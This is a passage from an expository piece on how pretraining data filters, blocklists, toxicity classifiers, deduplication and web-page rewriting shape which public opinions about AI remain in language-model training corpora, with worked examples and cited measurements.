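Mixing finished datasets has a similar effect. If the shares that Wettig and colleagues measured also hold for Ben Allal's mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, comments would make up about 7.6% of it, close to their original 8.3%, and personal blogs about 20%. But the mix would still contain about three times as much academic writing and knowledge-article text as the original corpus. In the example with only comments and articles, that increase would lower the wary share from 43% before filtering to 31%, even with comments near their original share.

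A more direct remedy is to set a separate threshold for each format. Wettig and colleagues set an amount of text for each combination of topic and format, then used the quality classifier to pick the highest-scoring pages within each one. A comment is then ranked against other comments on the same topic instead of against encyclopedia articles. The method raised the average benchmark score from 54.2% to 56.2% with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from 55.1% to 56.1% with DCLM's.

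A developer could use the method to keep the best 15% of every format, which would leave each format's share unchanged and the wary share in the example at 43%. But when Wettig and colleagues combined the method with quality filters, they set the amount of each format to maximise scores on MMLU and HellaSwag. The resulting mix had six times the natural share of academic writing, 0.7 times that of comments and almost no user reviews. With those amounts, the wary share in the example would be 28%, nearly as low as with FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone.

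## Word blocklists and toxicity filters

Quality classifiers are not designed to detect abuse and can let most of it through. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, trained a classifier to favour text like Wikipedia's and ran it on Common Crawl sentences that name a person. It kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier flagged as harmful. Developers who want to remove offensive text therefore use separate filters, which look for banned words or estimate how toxic the text is.

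These filters remove much less text than quality classifiers do. In the same test, word lists removed 0.4% to 4.2% of the mentions of people, toxicity classifiers removed less than 1%, and quality classifiers removed 11% to 45%.

### Word lists

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's C4 dataset, describes a filter that removed every page containing even one word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". Dodge, Sap and colleagues report in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that the list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs.

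Because one word is enough, long pages are at greater risk. If a proportion p of the words in some kind of writing are on the list, and they occur independently of each other, a page of n words has this chance of survival:

P(keep) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If one word in 10,000 is on the blocklist, a 40-word comment has a 99.6% chance of passing the filter, and a 2,400-word thread of sixty such comments has a 79% chance. If people are angrier and the rate rises to one in 1,000, the comment's chance falls to 96% and the thread's to 9%. When the filter removes a thread, it removes the polite comments along with the rude ones.

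C4 fits this pattern. Its word list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, so the removed pages were on average about three times as long as the others.

Some developers now use the list less strictly. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German model whose developers removed a text only if more than 0.5% of its words were on the German or English version of the list. This rule is stricter for short texts, since one listed word removes any text of fewer than 200 words, while the 2,400-word thread could contain 12 and be kept.

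### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, trained two on a public collection of labelled comments, one to detect hate and the other "not safe for work" text. They scored each sentence of their web pages separately and deleted only those above a threshold, so a page could stay in the dataset without its angriest sentences.

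Unlike a word list, a classifier can detect an insult that contains no obscenity. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) gives examples of comments that moderators removed, with scores from Perspective, a Google toxicity classifier. One comment called politicians stupid and demanded that people get opportunities on merit alone. It scored 0.83, above the 0.8 cut-off that Stranisci and Hardmeier used.

Perspective is worse at detecting sarcasm than name-calling. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) reports that Perspective picked up name-calling on Fox but missed snide remarks on MSNBC. A filter that uses Perspective is therefore probably more likely to remove a worker's comment calling the boss an idiot for buying a chatbot than a columnist's sarcastic remark about the same decision.

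Word lists miss a lot of hostility too. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that a second list of toxic terms matched only 0.01% of C4's pages, but a classifier found at least one toxic sentence in 5.75% of them. Classifiers also disagree. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the classifier used for The Pile flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

Toxicity filters remove only a small share of most corpora. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) reports setting aside 0.6% of the pages in a Hindi dataset as too toxic, and *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes the same cut-off for Portuguese. Both teams kept the rejected pages as a separate part of the dataset, so other researchers could check how many are about AI.

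### The audit of C4

Dodge and colleagues studied which pages C4's word list had removed. They used a model trained on 60 million tweets to estimate which variety of English each page most resembled.

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The labels are unreliable, however. In *Data Caricatures*, three native speakers of African American Language checked a sample of the pages that the same model had labelled African American. They found features of the language in 45% of the pages where the model was least confident, but in only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Nearly 15% of the pages labelled African American also shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics before the word list removed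 anything. The 42% may therefore partly reflect the removal of song lyrics rather than of people's everyday writing.

Newer filters seem to be skewed in a similar way. Thirteen of the 16 automated filters in *Data Caricatures* gave lower scores to web text labelled African American than to text labelled white, though the labels came from the same model.

Many of the pages the word list removed were not obscene. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics.

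C4's rule would remove some objections to AI, however politely people express them. For example, it would remove an article about a law against AI-generated porn, or a victim's account of an app that makes fake nude photos. "Sex", "porn" and "nude" were among the five words from the list that Stranisci and Hardmeier found most often.

In C4, 51.3% of pages were hosted in the United States. India, despite its tens of millions of English speakers, had only 3.4% as many. A site can be hosted outside its author's country, and these figures reflect the crawl and all of C4's filters, not just the word list. The crawl dates from April 2019, so C4 contains no reactions to ChatGPT.

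### The audit of 2026

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues published *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a broader audit using sentences from a 2024 crawl. They tested four pretraining filters: C4's word list, a list of slurs, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, which was trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three moderation models, which check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers.

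The table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged, by the group the sentence mentions. (Cisgender people are those who are not transgender.)

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
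| Llama Guard (moderation) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge (moderation) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (moderation) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

These rates are so high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. The 99.3% is the share of those flagged sentences about Central Americans that C4's list caught, not the share of all sentences about them that it would remove. Since the list consists mainly of sexual terms, a large batch of pornographic adverts could produce this result, though that is a guess. Among the pretraining filters, only C4's list flagged mentions of transgender people and Central Americans unusually often.

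Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by the filters and 91.3% of those flagged by the moderation models. This suggests that the systems remove a lot of harmless text, but only two people judged the sentences, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample also included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the percentages don't apply to flagged text in general.

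The audit has two further limits as evidence of whose views survive. It examined single sentences, whereas some filters drop whole pages. It also recorded whom a sentence mentions, not who wrote it, and a sentence that mentions transgender people may come from a transgender author or from someone hostile to them.

The students, who explained only some of their decisions, said they wanted to keep 54 sentences because they expressed a political viewpoint. One of these sentences accused the Democrats of using asylum to bring in future voters. None of the four filters flagged it, but all three moderation models did. A strong opinion without offensive words can therefore get into the training data and still be flagged by moderation models when a chatbot tries to express it.

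### Angry writing about AI

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, measured how toxic online writing about AI is, using posts made in 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026. They had a language model label a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Criticism of AI didn't count unless it was rude or insulting.

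| Type of community | Posts | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of AI | 270,869 | 4.4% |
| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% |
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% |
| Debate between the two sides | 8,896 | 24.7% |

AI's defenders were at least as rude as its opponents, and the differences between the last three types were not statistically significant. Removing every toxic post would raise the anti-AI communities' share of the posts from the two opposing camps from 74% to 76%. A toxicity filter therefore doesn't necessarily favour people who like AI.

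The general communities are a better guide to ordinary opinion. There, 67.5% of the toxic posts attacked AI systems or companies, which amounts to about 3% of all posts. If, hypothetically, 40% of all posts in these communities were critical of AI, removing every toxic post would reduce that share only to about 39%, but it would remove all of the most hostile criticism.

Other evidence suggests that most unhappy posts are civil enough to survive filtering. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) reports that 66% of 3,789 Reddit posts about AI in high schools expressed negative emotion. Negative emotion is a much broader category than toxicity, and the posts came from different communities, but 66% is far higher than 4.4%.

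Filtering can remove the anger from a complaint about AI while keeping the objection. For example, an illustrator might write, "A company trained its model on my drawings. These people are thieving bastards. I've lost half my clients." A filter like Dolma's might delete the second sentence and keep the other two, making the complaint sound more formal.

The restaurant worker's 40-word comment about the chatbot that gets orders wrong has no offensive words, so it would pass a word list. With one swear word added, it would fail C4's rule and exceed the German model's limit almost five times over. A filter that works sentence by sentence would also remove the whole comment, because it is all one sentence. Praise for a chatbot would fail the word lists too if it included a swear word, though a classifier trained to detect hate might let it through.

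The claim that intensity disappears before direction is an inference from these figures, which don't measure the effect of filtering. Zhang and colleagues studied only posts that start discussions and excluded deleted posts, so the replies and the worst abuse are missing. Their model also mislabelled some posts: compared with human judgements, 73% of the posts it called toxic were toxic, and it found 79% of the toxic posts. Real filters make different mistakes, and may also remove blunt but civil complaints.

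### Why developers filter, and the case of GPT-NL

C4's creators filtered out offensive language because they considered it unlikely to help with their model's intended tasks. Soldaini and colleagues wanted to make models less likely to produce toxic text, and found that their filters also improved scores on HellaSwag. The developers of *JoyAI-LLM Flash* cite safety and ethical guidelines. These are sensible aims for a product that millions of people will use, though Stranisci's team cite earlier research in which toxicity filtering made models safer but lowered their benchmark scores.

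Developers such as Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods of detecting toxicity discriminate against minority groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no mention of a filter for harmful pretraining text in some of them, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

Developers can also avoid offensive text by not collecting it. GPT-NL is a Dutch model funded by the country's Ministry of Economic Affairs. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) write in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* that the team left out Reddit and most of Common Crawl partly because such sources may be rich in "discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions". Copyright was another reason. The team accepted only permissively licensed text, a rule that would have excluded most forum posts anyway.

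Municipal council documents make up 39% of the corpus's 36 billion Dutch tokens, and most of the rest comes from other government bodies, courts, archives and translated YouTube transcripts. Ordinary web pages supply about 0.1%. The team also trained the model on about 25 billion Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners, so it can learn about AI from journalists, officials and perhaps YouTubers.

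Leaving out forums removes polite complaints about AI along with rude ones, so it can change the balance of opinion as well as its intensity. The public corpus contains almost nothing from the Dutch people who argue about AI on forums today. It still includes offensive opinions from the Dutch archives, whose digitised works are at least 100 years old, because the team kept the archives' large amount of harmful material for its historical value.

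## Deduplication and opinions that many people repeat

The filters described so far score each page separately, so a page's chance of passing doesn't depend on how many other people share its author's opinion. Deduplication compares pages and removes repeated text, so when hundreds of people post the same statement, it can leave only one copy.

### Why developers remove repeated text

Much of the repetition on the web has nothing to do with opinion. *LLM360 K2* (2025) mentions templates that appear millions of times, good articles reposted on other sites, and pages that Common Crawl captures more than once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared more than 61,000 times in C4, even after C4's creators had removed some duplicates.

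Developers worry that models will memorise repeated text. Lee's team trained models on C4 with and without thorough deduplication, then generated text from them without prompts. With the original data, 1.9% of the generated tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training text, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% with deduplicated data. Deduplication also made the datasets up to 19% smaller, which saved computing time, and the resulting models predicted most text at least as well as those trained on the original data.

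Models trained on deduplicated data did worse only at predicting text that had near-copies in the original training data. Repetition had helped the model trained on the original data learn that text better, so the number of copies does affect what a model learns.

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) gives the usual justification for deduplication, that repeated documents "add no new knowledge" and waste computation. This is reasonable for recipes and news reports but only partly true for opinions. The 400th copy of a complaint adds no new argument, but it may be evidence that another person agrees with it.

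### Exact copies

The simplest method computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from each page's text and removes pages whose fingerprints match. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, this step removed about two thirds of the pages that had passed the earlier filters. Ettinger and colleagues then removed 24% of the rest as near-copies.

Other pipelines compare individual paragraphs. *CCNet* (2019) describes one that removed repeated paragraphs, which made up 70% of the text in a crawl. When comparing paragraphs, the pipeline ignored capital letters, punctuation and accents, and treated all numbers as the same. This removes menus and cookie warnings, but it can't distinguish them from a short opinion that many people type. If "AI art is theft!" and "ai art is theft" each formed a paragraph on different pages, they would count as duplicates.

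Lee and colleagues searched for any run of 50 tokens that appeared word for word in more than one place. Emami Gohari and colleagues adapted this method for GneissWeb, keeping the first occurrence of a repeated passage and cutting the later ones. A page can therefore lose a long quotation but keep the writer's remarks about it. Lee's team warn that the method might also remove an attribution that many pages share, so that a model learns a statement without learning who made it.

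### How MinHash finds near-copies

Exact matching of whole pages misses copies with small changes. Most developers find these with MinHash, a method from 1997. It divides each page into overlapping sequences of words, usually five words long. A text of 150 words has 146 such sequences: words 1 to 5, words 2 to 6, and so on.

The Jaccard similarity of two pages, s, is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences that appear in either. Calculating s for every pair of pages on the web would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function turns each sequence into an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest number for each page. The smallest number across both pages is equally likely to come from any of their distinct sequences. The two recorded numbers match only if it comes from a sequence the pages share, so the probability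 of a match is s.

Penedo and colleagues repeated this with 112 hash functions for FineWeb and divided the results into 14 groups of eight. Two pages match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. The probability of this is s⁸ for a single group, so the probability of a match somewhere is

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two pages with a similarity of 0.7 match 56% of the time, and two with a similarity of 0.85 match 98.8% of the time. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes the same method, run with 9,000 hash functions for a sharper cut-off.

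The program then groups matching pages into clusters. If page A matches page B and page B matches page C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C don't match each other. FineWeb's program keeps one randomly chosen page from each cluster.

Two people who make the same point in their own words will share almost no five-word sequences. Even if their pages had a similarity of 0.1, MinHash would match them in only about one of every seven million comparisons. Deduplication with MinHash therefore removes extra copies of the same text but keeps opinions that people wrote independently.

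### A petition with 400 copies

Suppose 400 people post the same 150-word petition about AI on separate pages, and each adds ten different words at the end, as people do in real public consultations. Any two posts share 146 five-word sequences, and each has ten that the other lacks. Their similarity is therefore 146/166, or 88%, which gives the program a 99.8% chance of matching them. It groups all 400 posts into one cluster, keeps one, and discards the other 399, along with the words those people added.

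People who write more of their own text have a better chance of staying in the corpus:

| Words each person adds | Similarity of two posts | Chance that two posts match | Posts left out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 99.8% | 1 |
| 25 | 74% | 75% | About 5 |
| 50 | 59% | 20% | About 100 |
| 100 | 42% | 1.4% | Over 320 |

Clustering explains why so few posts are left even though two posts have only a 20% chance of matching. When a post adds 50 words to the petition, 146 of its 196 sequences come from the petition. The post joins the cluster if all eight of its smallest numbers in at least one of the 14 groups come from those 146 sequences, which happens to about three quarters of the posts.

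MinHash can also treat opposite opinions as duplicates. If someone changes only the word "oppose" to "support" in the middle of the petition, five of the 146 sequences change. The two versions are still 93% similar and almost certain to match, and the program keeps one at random. Changing three widely spaced words still leaves a 95% chance of a match. Few people would rewrite an opponent's petition this way, but a campaign website might offer supporting and opposing versions of the same letter.

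Page layout also affects what gets removed. MinHash compares whole pages, so it would not compare the 400 statements with each other if they were all on one page. But if each copy of the petition were on its own line, FineWeb's rule against duplicated lines would probably remove the entire page.

The number of copies left depends heavily on engineering choices. Ettinger's team divided their pages into 32 parts and searched for near-copies within each part, so up to 32 copies of the petition could pass that stage. A later stage that cuts out repeated passages might then remove much of their text. Penedo's team deduplicated each crawl separately, so FineWeb could contain one copy for every crawl that captured the petition. If ten crawls captured it, FineWeb could contain ten copies, the same number as for a blog post that nobody copied but that ten crawls also captured.

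### News, press releases and individual posts

Many quality classifiers favour polished prose, but deduplication can remove more of it than of ordinary web text because professional writing is often copied. Lee and colleagues flagged 13.6% of the articles in a news dataset as near-duplicates, compared with 3.0% of C4's pages and 0.4% of Wikipedia's. Many of the news duplicates were the same article on several sites with slightly different formatting. Removing them makes individual writing a larger share of the corpus, but only slightly at these rates. Even if every flagged text were removed, news would lose only about a tenth of its weight relative to ordinary web pages. The news dataset and C4 had already been partly deduplicated, so the original gap between them may have been larger.

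Deduplication could shift the balance of opinion much more in a particular dispute. Suppose 400 people post the same petition criticising AI, and 100 people write their own posts welcoming it. Before deduplication, 80% of the texts are critical. Afterwards, only one copy of the petition remains, so one text in 101 is critical. If instead 400 websites reprint a company's announcement about its AI product, and 100 people write their own complaints, deduplication raises the critical share from 20% to 99%.

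Deduplication reduces the share of whichever side relies more on copied text, and nobody seems to have measured which side that is in writing about AI. Both sides produce text that gets copied, such as critics' petitions and companies' press releases. Syndicated news carries both warnings and product launches, so it could shift the balance either way.

### FineWeb's deduplication experiment

Penedo and colleagues deduplicated all 96 of their crawls together, expecting this to produce a better dataset than deduplicating each one separately. They started with the newest crawl and worked backwards, removing any page from an older crawl that matched one they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion of about 36 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of the result was barely better than one trained without deduplication.

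To find out why, the team examined a crawl from 2013. Joint deduplication had kept 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. The team deduplicated the removed text separately, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that text and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more adverts, meaningless lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens in total and produced better models, so the team adopted that method.

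Most of the 2013 text that joint deduplication kept did not reappear in later crawls. This text presumably included some sincere posts from blogs and forums that later closed, but the experiment suggests that much of it was spam and clutter. Giving uncopied text more weight therefore doesn't necessarily increase the share of ordinary people's opinions.

Penedo's team also used this kept text when they designed FineWeb's own heuristic rules. They compared two versions of an old crawl, and the kept text was the weaker one. Its pages more often lacked lines that end in punctuation, which led to the punctuation rule. That rule checks all pages for a feature that was more common in pages nobody had copied, and removes those that have it.

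Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found more evidence that copied pages are better for benchmarks. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on different samples of the DCLM dataset, which still contains many duplicates, and averaged their scores on 22 tasks:

| Sample | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random pages, with their duplicates in the same proportion as before | 34.1 |
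| Random pages after removing all near-duplicates | 41.7 |
| Random pages from the original dataset | 44.4 |
| One copy of each page that had at least seven duplicates | 45.8 |

Training on many copies of the same page hurt the model, even though pages with many copies were good training material. The last sample left out more than 96% of the dataset's documents.

Fang and colleagues got the best result, 46.1, by ranking each page on its DCLM classifier score and on its number of copies, then using the worse of the two ranks. Under this method, a page that nobody has copied ranks near the bottom, however well it scores on the classifier. That would include most individual posts about AI, while a widely reprinted column could rank near the top.

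### Repeating popular pages

Some developers now remove duplicates and then put some repetition back. *K2-V2* (2025) explains that this lets them decide how often each text appears instead of accepting the frequencies in their sources.

*FineWeb2* describes an earlier scheme that repeats a page according to the size of its cluster. A page with 2 to 5 duplicates appears three times, one with up to 100 appears five times, one with up to 1,000 appears eight times, and one with more appears ten times. The petition, which 400 people posted, would appear eight times. In the example with 100 posts that welcome AI, posts critical of AI would make up 7% of the total, compared with 1% after ordinary deduplication and 80% before it. If 4,000 people had posted the petition, it would appear only two more times.

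The FineWeb2 team rejected those weights because the most-copied pages tended to be of low quality. Instead, they calculated how often pages from clusters of each size failed their heuristic filters. In French, the failure rate was above average for pages with no copies and for the most-copied pages, and lower in between. Most other languages they checked had a similar pattern. Pages whose cluster size had the lowest failure rate appear ten times, and pages whose cluster size had an above-average failure rate appear once.

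This scheme improved benchmark scores, but it undoes the advantage that deduplication gives to individual writing. An essay reposted by a moderate number of French websites could appear ten times, while a post nobody had copied would appear once. The weights also depend on the heuristic filters, so filters that favor well-punctuated pages affect how often a text appears as well as whether it survives. The team acknowledge that their benchmarks don't measure bias or diversity.

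*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a dataset of European Portuguese, takes a similar approach. It gives more weight to pages from larger clusters of duplicates, but limits the weight for very large clusters on the assumption that they are spam or boilerplate. A petition copied onto enough pages could also reach that limit.

In *xGen-small Technical Report*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025) observe that pipelines of this kind usually make repetition grow roughly with the logarithm of the original number of copies. They argue that developers should record the original frequency and use it openly when they choose training text. For their own models, they recorded the number of crawls and websites each text appeared in. The number of websites is a better guide to how many people or organisations chose to publish a text, though one person can run many sites. They also kept several versions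 from each cluster, which in the petition example would preserve the words that a few more people added.

### Comments that make the same point

Semantic deduplication looks for texts with similar meanings, even if they share few word sequences. It uses an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measures how close the lists are, usually by cosine similarity. Unlike MinHash, it could treat comments that people wrote independently as duplicates.

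After MinHash, *CuraWeb* used semantic deduplication to remove another 19.4% of its pages, leaving 6.4 billion. This step mainly targeted pages that differed only in details, such as tax calculators for different places, and repeated captures of the same page. *CuraWeb* doesn't report what happened to comments or opinions.

The method often mistakes different texts for duplicates. The CuraWeb team had GPT-4o check pairs of texts at each level of similarity. It found that 37.5% of pairs scoring 0.99 or above were not real duplicates, rising to 85% for pairs between 0.90 and 0.92. The team therefore stopped removing texts after a single match. Each match now adds penalty points, from 2 for a similarity just above 0.90 to 8 for one of at least 0.99, and the program removes a text only if its total exceeds 10. This reduced the error rates to 28% and 44%, respectively.

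The point system is more likely to remove common texts than unusual ones. It keeps a comment with one extremely close match, which gets 8 points, but removes a comment with six looser matches, which gets 12, even though most pairs at that level of similarity are not duplicates. If many people made the same complaint about AI in similar terms, each complaint would have many matches and a greater chance of removal. This is an inference from the rules, because nobody seems to have tested how much similarity such a program finds between independent comments about AI.

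CuraWeb's developers also reduced repetition when they chose the final training text. They sorted pages into about 49,000 groups by content and gave pages in tightly packed groups a lower diversity score, which made up 40% of each page's sampling weight. This too would tend to reduce the weight of a point that many people make and leave more room for rare ones. Albalak and colleagues suggest that selecting for diversity can reduce bias for this reason. However, protecting minority opinions this way also hides how few people expressed them.

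Developers may come to rely more on semantic deduplication as models grow. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, measured how individual texts changed models during training. In small models, a text and its translation often had quite different effects. In more capable models, the effects were more alike, so texts with the same meaning increasingly worked like exact copies. Their simplified model estimates how many independent texts would provide as much information as n texts with K different meanings:

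n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly a model responds to texts with the same meaning. For 400 comments that make one point, K is 1. To take two illustrative values, the comments count as about 19 independent texts if ρ is 0.05 and about two if ρ is 0.5. The experiment also used translations and slightly garbled copies, which are much closer in meaning than most comments by different people.

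### The missing count

The only information that deduplication is certain to remove is how many times a text appeared. This count is an unreliable measure of how many people support a view, because a bot may have posted the text repeatedly, a website may repeat it on every page, or the crawler may have collected the same page more than once. Without the count, though, a model trained on the deduplicated text has even less evidence of how popular a view is. The model may still learn this from other pages that report it, such as an article saying that 400 people signed a petition.

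There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 of how deduplication affects minority or popular views, about AI or anything else. Lee and colleagues did not examine what kinds of text deduplication removes, and later work has mostly measured benchmark scores.

Researchers could put the same questions about AI to the existing Pythia models, which come in matching versions trained on either The Pile or a deduplicated copy. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out a flaw in this comparison. The deduplicated copy has only about 207 billion tokens and the models trained on about 300 billion, so the "deduplicated" models saw much of their text twice. The Pile also predates ChatGPT. A more direct test would compare the opinions in widely copied pages about AI with those in pages that appeared only once, using the cluster sizes that the FineWeb2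 team saved.

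## Rewriting rejected text in a more polished style

Retention rates for comments and articles can't show whether a classifier responds to style or to content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz) separates the two by rewriting 100,000 random FineWeb pages in a different style, keeping their information the same, and scoring them again.

### The same information in encyclopedia style

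A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrote each page in the style of Wikipedia. Its instructions were to include every fact, add none, keep names and dates exact, and stay within 10% of the original length. Three classifiers then scored both versions from 0 to 5: FineWeb-Edu's, which grades pages on their value for teaching schoolchildren, and two similar ones that Su and colleagues trained for Nemotron-CC.

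| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that rose from 2 or below to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral version | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron version | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives FineWeb-Edu's figure as about 7% rather than 6%. Either is a large change for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of FineWeb's text. But most pages failed in both versions, so style is only part of what the classifiers measure.

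Rewriting a review of a chocolate-flavoured tea in a more polished style raised its score from 0.52 to 2.76, which FineWeb-Edu's developers would round up to 3, enough to keep the review. The reviewer had called the tea "one of the most perfect cups of teas I've had". In the new version, "a user recently prepared a cup of tea" and described it that way. The rewrite teaches no more about any school subject than the original. When a cheerful post inviting readers to reply with a haiku was rewritten, its score rose from −0.04 to 1.79, still too low to pass. The score of a computing lesson, already 4.17, barely changed.

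Part of the problem may come from the large language model whose grades the FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained to predict. Three master's students and a similar model each graded the same 100 pages using the same instructions, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose those pages from the ones whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary pages.

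The rewriting model probably made some mistakes, and it may have removed clutter as well as changing the style, so style may not account for the whole rise. The rise is still the most direct evidence that wording affects a classifier's output. Two people could make the same point about AI and get different results because one writes more like an encyclopedia.

### How developers rewrite web pages

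Developers also rewrite web pages to get more training text. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a forecast that developers will run out of public web text between 2026 and 2032. In 2024, Maini and colleagues showed that language models improved when trained on web pages that a medium-sized model had paraphrased. They asked the paraphrasing model for high-quality English "as in sentences on Wikipedia", and later projects have reused their prompt.

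Su and colleagues used that prompt to remove errors and repetition from the lowest-scoring pages in Nemotron-CC while keeping useful information. The rewriting reduced the text from 403 billion tokens to 336 billion. In a test with 8-billion-parameter models, replacing the original low-quality pages with the rewrites raised the average benchmark score from 52.5% to 54.0%. But the score on MMLU, the exam in school and university subjects, fell from 48.2% to 47.1%. The team suggest that the rewriting may have introduced false information, but did not check the new text against the old.

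Nemotron-CC used five prompts to rewrite its highest-scoring pages, turning 451 billion tokens into about 1.5 trillion, so only about 18% of its rewritten text came from low-scoring pages. One of the prompts includes an instruction to disregard content without "useful facts or knowledge", so even a well-written opinion piece about AI could lose its opinions.

Some developers rewrite only pages that already score well. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens. The developers' data supplier generated about 6.5 trillion tokens by rewriting high-quality web pages, for example as questions and answers or in a more instructional tone. This produces more of the kind of writing that filters already favour, without recovering any of the pages they reject.

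Nguyen's team tried to recycle the rejected pages. They presented each page to Llama 3.3 70B as a draft by an AI assistant and instructed the model to improve it as an expert would. The new version had to be at least as long as the draft and leave out "any noise or digression". A classifier modelled on DCLM's then kept the best 10% of the rewrites. About 82% of these came from pages that DCLM's own filter would have discarded. Adding them to the best original pages raised the average score on 22 tasks by 1.0 percentage point for a 1-billion-parameter model and by 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

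Prompting a model to rewrite a text doesn't guarantee that the new version will be faithful to the original. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) instead trained small rewriting models with rewards for higher quality scores and for staying close to the original in meaning, structure and length. Including the rewritten text in training raised average scores by 3.7% to 14.5% relative to training on the original pages alone.

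FinePhrase, a dataset from April 2026, changes pages more drastically. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a small model to turn FineWeb pages into maths problems, tables, tutorials and FAQs, 486 billion tokens in all. Models trained on a mix of the tables and good original pages averaged 17.2 points on 12 benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for DCLM. In an earlier experiment, the team rewrote pages with the lowest educational scores as tutorials and mixed them with the highest-scoring originals. This mix scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for the high-scoring originals alone and 8.8 for the low-scoring ones alone.

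These projects can rewrite only text that passed the cruder filters. Nguyen's team, Yu and Xiong, and Niklaus's team all started from collections already filtered by heuristic rules. Su's team also applied such rules to their low-scoring pages, and discarded any rewrite shorter than 50 tokens.

### A complaint before and after

Suppose the restaurant worker from the earlier example writes a longer post with full stops, so that it gets past those rules:

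My boss at the diner got us one of them AI things to take the orders. I might be wrong, I only do evenings, but I reckon it gets about one in five wrong. They already cut two people off my shift. Ain't nobody asked us. Now I'm the one saying sorry to folks all night for something I never did. It makes me sick. Maybe it'll get better, I don't know. I just hope I'm not next.

An encyclopedia-style version, also invented, might read:

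A diner employee reported that management had introduced an AI system to take customer orders. The employee, who works evenings, said the system gets about 20% of orders wrong. The shift lost two positions, and management did not consult staff. The employee now apologizes to customers for the system's errors and dislikes having to do so. The employee also said the system may improve and expressed concern about future job losses.

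| Part of the post | Original | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | AI that takes orders | Stays |
| Claims | Wrong orders, two job cuts, no consultation | Stay |
| Speaker | "I", "us" | Goes; the post is now about "the employee" |
| Feeling | "makes me sick" | Mostly goes; "dissatisfaction" is much weaker |
| Hedges | "I might be wrong", "I reckon" | Mostly go; a guess now looks like a measurement |
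| Dialect | "one of them AI things", "ain't nobody" | Goes |
| Who cut the jobs | "They" | Goes |

The new version reads like a journalist's summary, although no journalist spoke to the worker. It is still critical of AI, but it conveys little of the worker's anger or of how unfair it feels to apologise for a machine's mistakes.

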